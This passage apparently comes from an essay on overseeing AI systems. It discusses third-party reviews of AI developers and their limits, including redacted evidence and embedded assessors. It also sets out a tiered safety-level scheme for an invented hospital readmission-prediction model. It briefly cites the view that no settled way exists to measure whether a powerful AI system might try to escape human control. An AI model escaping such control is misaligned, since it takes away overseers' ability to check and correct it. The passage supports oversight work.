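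The value of outside review, the usual answer to a developer that judges itself, depends on the terms. METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The company made no redactions, and METR says that its conclusions didn't change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private data, under different terms. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

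Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Auditors can check whether a company kept a promise, but they have little to check if it promised only to keep risk "low".

OpenAI has since invited four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to work inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for secure on-site access, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to settle disputes. Better access should help, and the arrangement will be convincing if the reviewers can also publish a disagreement that the company would rather keep private.

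### A scheme for the invented hospital

The hospital needs less, and one page is enough for its safety levels. The possible harm is that a patient who needs a follow-up call doesn't get one.

| Level | What puts the system there | How nurses may use the score | What allows a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | Every indicator is within its limit | To choose whom to phone | – |
| 2. Watch | More missed appointments, a software change, or a new model version that has passed its update gate | To choose whom to phone, while staff make extra checks | One month of complete outcomes within the limits |
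| 3. Restricted | More than 12% readmitted in group A in a week; or in group B, more than 16% in a week or 12% over two months | To add patients to the list; nurses phone everyone in the affected group | 95% confidence that the group's rate is less than two points above the prediction |
| 4. Off | Serious harm that staff trace to the score, or no reliable outcomes for 60 days | Not at all; nurses follow the manual procedure | A new approval, as for a new system |

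Four rules go with the table:

1. Anyone in charge of a shift can raise the level at once, giving a reason in writing.
2. Only the safety committee can lower it, one level at a time. The committee includes a statistician from another hospital, and the model's developers have no vote.
3. The committee reviews the two-point tolerance once a year, but never while the system is at level 3 or 4. When predictions change, staff recalculate the limits from the same tolerance.
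4. Any new use of the score, such as deciding when patients can go home, needs its own analysis of harm and its own levels.

In the example, missed appointments in group B put the system at level 2. The first complete week of outcomes, with about 47 readmissions among 233 patients, moves it to level 3. Group A's rate of 11% stays within its limit. Recalibrating every score by the same amount would not lower the level, because group B's prediction would still be about eight points too low.

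Adding the closure of the local clinic as a predictor raises group B's average prediction to 20%. Outcomes vary more at that rate, so the committee needs about 3,400 patients from group B. That takes three and a half months, plus 30 days for the last outcomes. If the calls prevent readmissions, the group may pass sooner. That would be good evidence that the service is safe but not that the model is accurate, so staff must check the model separately. Until the committee lowers the level, nurses make about 1,450 calls a month instead of the 950 that the corrected model recommends.
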